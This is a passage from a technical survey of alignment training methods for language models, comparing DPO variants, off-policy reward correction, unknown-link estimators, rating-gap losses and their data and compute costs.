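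Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the method with unmodified weights on a toy problem, using a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of reweighting came close to the optimal policy. Their language-model experiments used a large reward model as the true reward and measured how often it scored the generated summaries higher than reference ones. With Pythia 1B, averaged over three seeds, this rate was 44% for DPO, 63% for PPO and 74% for three rounds of the new method. With Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 65% to 80%.

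The reweighting probably explains little of this improvement. To limit variance, the language-model runs raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy makes e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would then keep about 90% of its weight. In the spelling example, a tenfold difference in weights would shrink to 0.2%, leaving the fit at about 0.40. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy in each round. In a test with one seed, this change raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% without refitting the reward model. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

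*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses without importance weights. It treats the labelled responses as a source domain and the new, unlabelled ones as a target domain, and trains the reward model to generalize from the first to the second. In one set of PPO runs, this sped up training and improved the true reward on a separate evaluation set. The approach assumes that the features that predict preferences will still predict them in the same way as the policy changes. The developer cannot check this assumption without new labels.

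### An unknown link function

Kallus drops the assumption that the link function is logistic. If the policy class contains the intended policy, the probability that y beats y′ must be some increasing function Ψ of the difference between their log ratios, log(π_θ/π_ref). Econometricians call this a single-index model because the probability depends on the pair only through one number. When Ψ is unknown, so is the scale of that number, so the developer limits the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of choosing β.

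Kallus develops three ways to fit the policy. PSPO alternates between updating the policy and fitting the best increasing curve for Ψ. OSPO estimates Ψ by smoothing the observed choices, and its loss is constructed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. RSPO avoids estimating Ψ by ranking whole comparisons, so that those with larger predicted gaps are won more often. For use with neural networks, he approximates RSPO with the loss

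Σ_{i,j} log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)),

where s_i is the difference in log ratios between the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i. DPO with β = 1 has the same form but with one comparison at a time.

These methods need data that show how reward gaps add up. In the earlier example of a wrong link, annotators chose A over C 97.1% of the time, and chose D over C and B over D 84.1% of the time each. If the link is unknown, these rates show only that the gap between A and C is larger than each of the other two gaps. It could be larger or smaller than their sum, so the data don't determine whether A or B has the higher reward. Comparing B with C directly would determine this, because annotators would choose B 97.7% of the time, slightly more often than they chose A over C.

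Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons among ten responses, using a link that averages two shifted logistic curves, the same form that position bias produces. DPO got worse as the curves moved apart, while OSPO did best throughout. A test with Qwen3-0.6B and a rank-16 adapter gave similar results, but with only four replications. In that test, the approximation to RSPO was the most stable of the three, even though it uses a logistic loss and the theorem for RSPO does not apply to it.

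A flexible link does not help when the policy class is too small. On the ten-to-one spelling data, the best increasing link for a positive θ fits better than the best one for a negative θ, so PSPO also moves θ in the wrong direction. The KL limit then determines how far θ moves. With a limit of 0.2, the value used in the simulations, θ is about 0.84 and the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 12%.

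### Rating gaps

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add to each comparison an estimate of how much better the preferred response is, such as the gap between two scores from GPT-4. Their method ML-RDPO adds a squared error to the DPO loss,

−log σ(h) + (g − h)²/(2V),

where h is the implicit reward gap, g is the rating gap and V reflects how noisy the ratings are. Another version, RDPO, subtracts (β/β₁)g from h inside the DPO loss. This changes the target to a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β + r̂/β₁), where r̂ is the rating and β₁ controls its influence.

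Ratings help most when one response is much better than the other. Annotators choose a response that is 5 units better 99.3% of the time and one that is 6 units better 99.8% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. The standard bound on DPO's error grows exponentially with the largest reward. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence, and that moderately inaccurate ones still help. RDPO had the highest average win rate across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chatbot responses, and ML-RDPO came second.

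All of this theory assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward. Without that assumption, perfect ratings do not prevent the reversal. On the ten-to-one data, a squared-error fit to the true gaps gives +0.4, almost the same value as DPO, so combining the two losses changes little. RDPO with exact ratings and β₁ = β does worse, because it counts the reward twice and moves βθ to 1.04.

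Ratings might be more valuable when annotators have different needs. If students all used the scale in the same way, a rating from each could show that low-income students care more about grant information than others do about essay advice, which comparisons alone cannot show. However, Viano and colleagues model a single reward that all annotators share.

### Larger model classes, better-chosen pairs and costs

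The most direct remedy for a policy class that is too small is to enlarge it. In the spelling example, a second parameter that adjusts the mixed response would bring the intended policy into the class. The maximum penalised reward would rise from 1.15 to 1.31, and the pair weights would no longer affect the limit. AuxDPO, by contrast, can only approach the best policy in the existing class. Raising an adapter's rank from 8 to 64 multiplies its parameters by eight, but they still amount to only 3% of those in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. However, a larger class does not help if the preference model is wrong, and it may need more data.

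Developers can also choose which pairs to compare, for example by having the reference policy generate both responses. With existing data, they can instead weight each comparison by how often its pair should occur, divided by how often it does. In the spelling example, reweighting pairs from ten-to-one to equal frequencies moves DPO's limit from 0.40 to −0.43. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 if the comparisons were collected at equal frequencies. Equal weights are not always best, as in the example with two equally good responses, and estimating pair frequencies is difficult when each pair of long responses appears only once. But reweighting requires no new labels and would be a useful baseline for AuxDPO.

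The table gives the additional costs relative to DPO, or to two-stage RLHF in the case of off-policy correction.

| Method | Additional data | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|
| AuxDPO | None | Reference-policy gradients for each batch; two extra variables per comparison |
| DRPO | None | A preference model; new responses from the policy throughout training |
| VRPO | Unlabelled pairs from the reference policy | An auxiliary preference model |
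| Off-policy correction | Probabilities under the policy that generated the data | A new reward-model fit in each round |
| Unknown link | Comparisons that connect three or more responses | Repeated curve fitting for PSPO and OSPO; very little for the approximation to RSPO |
| Rating gaps | A rating gap for each pair | Very little |
| Larger trainable class | Possibly more comparisons | More memory for gradients and optimiser state |
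| New pairs by design | New labels | Generating the responses |
| Reweighted pairs | Estimated pair frequencies | Very little |
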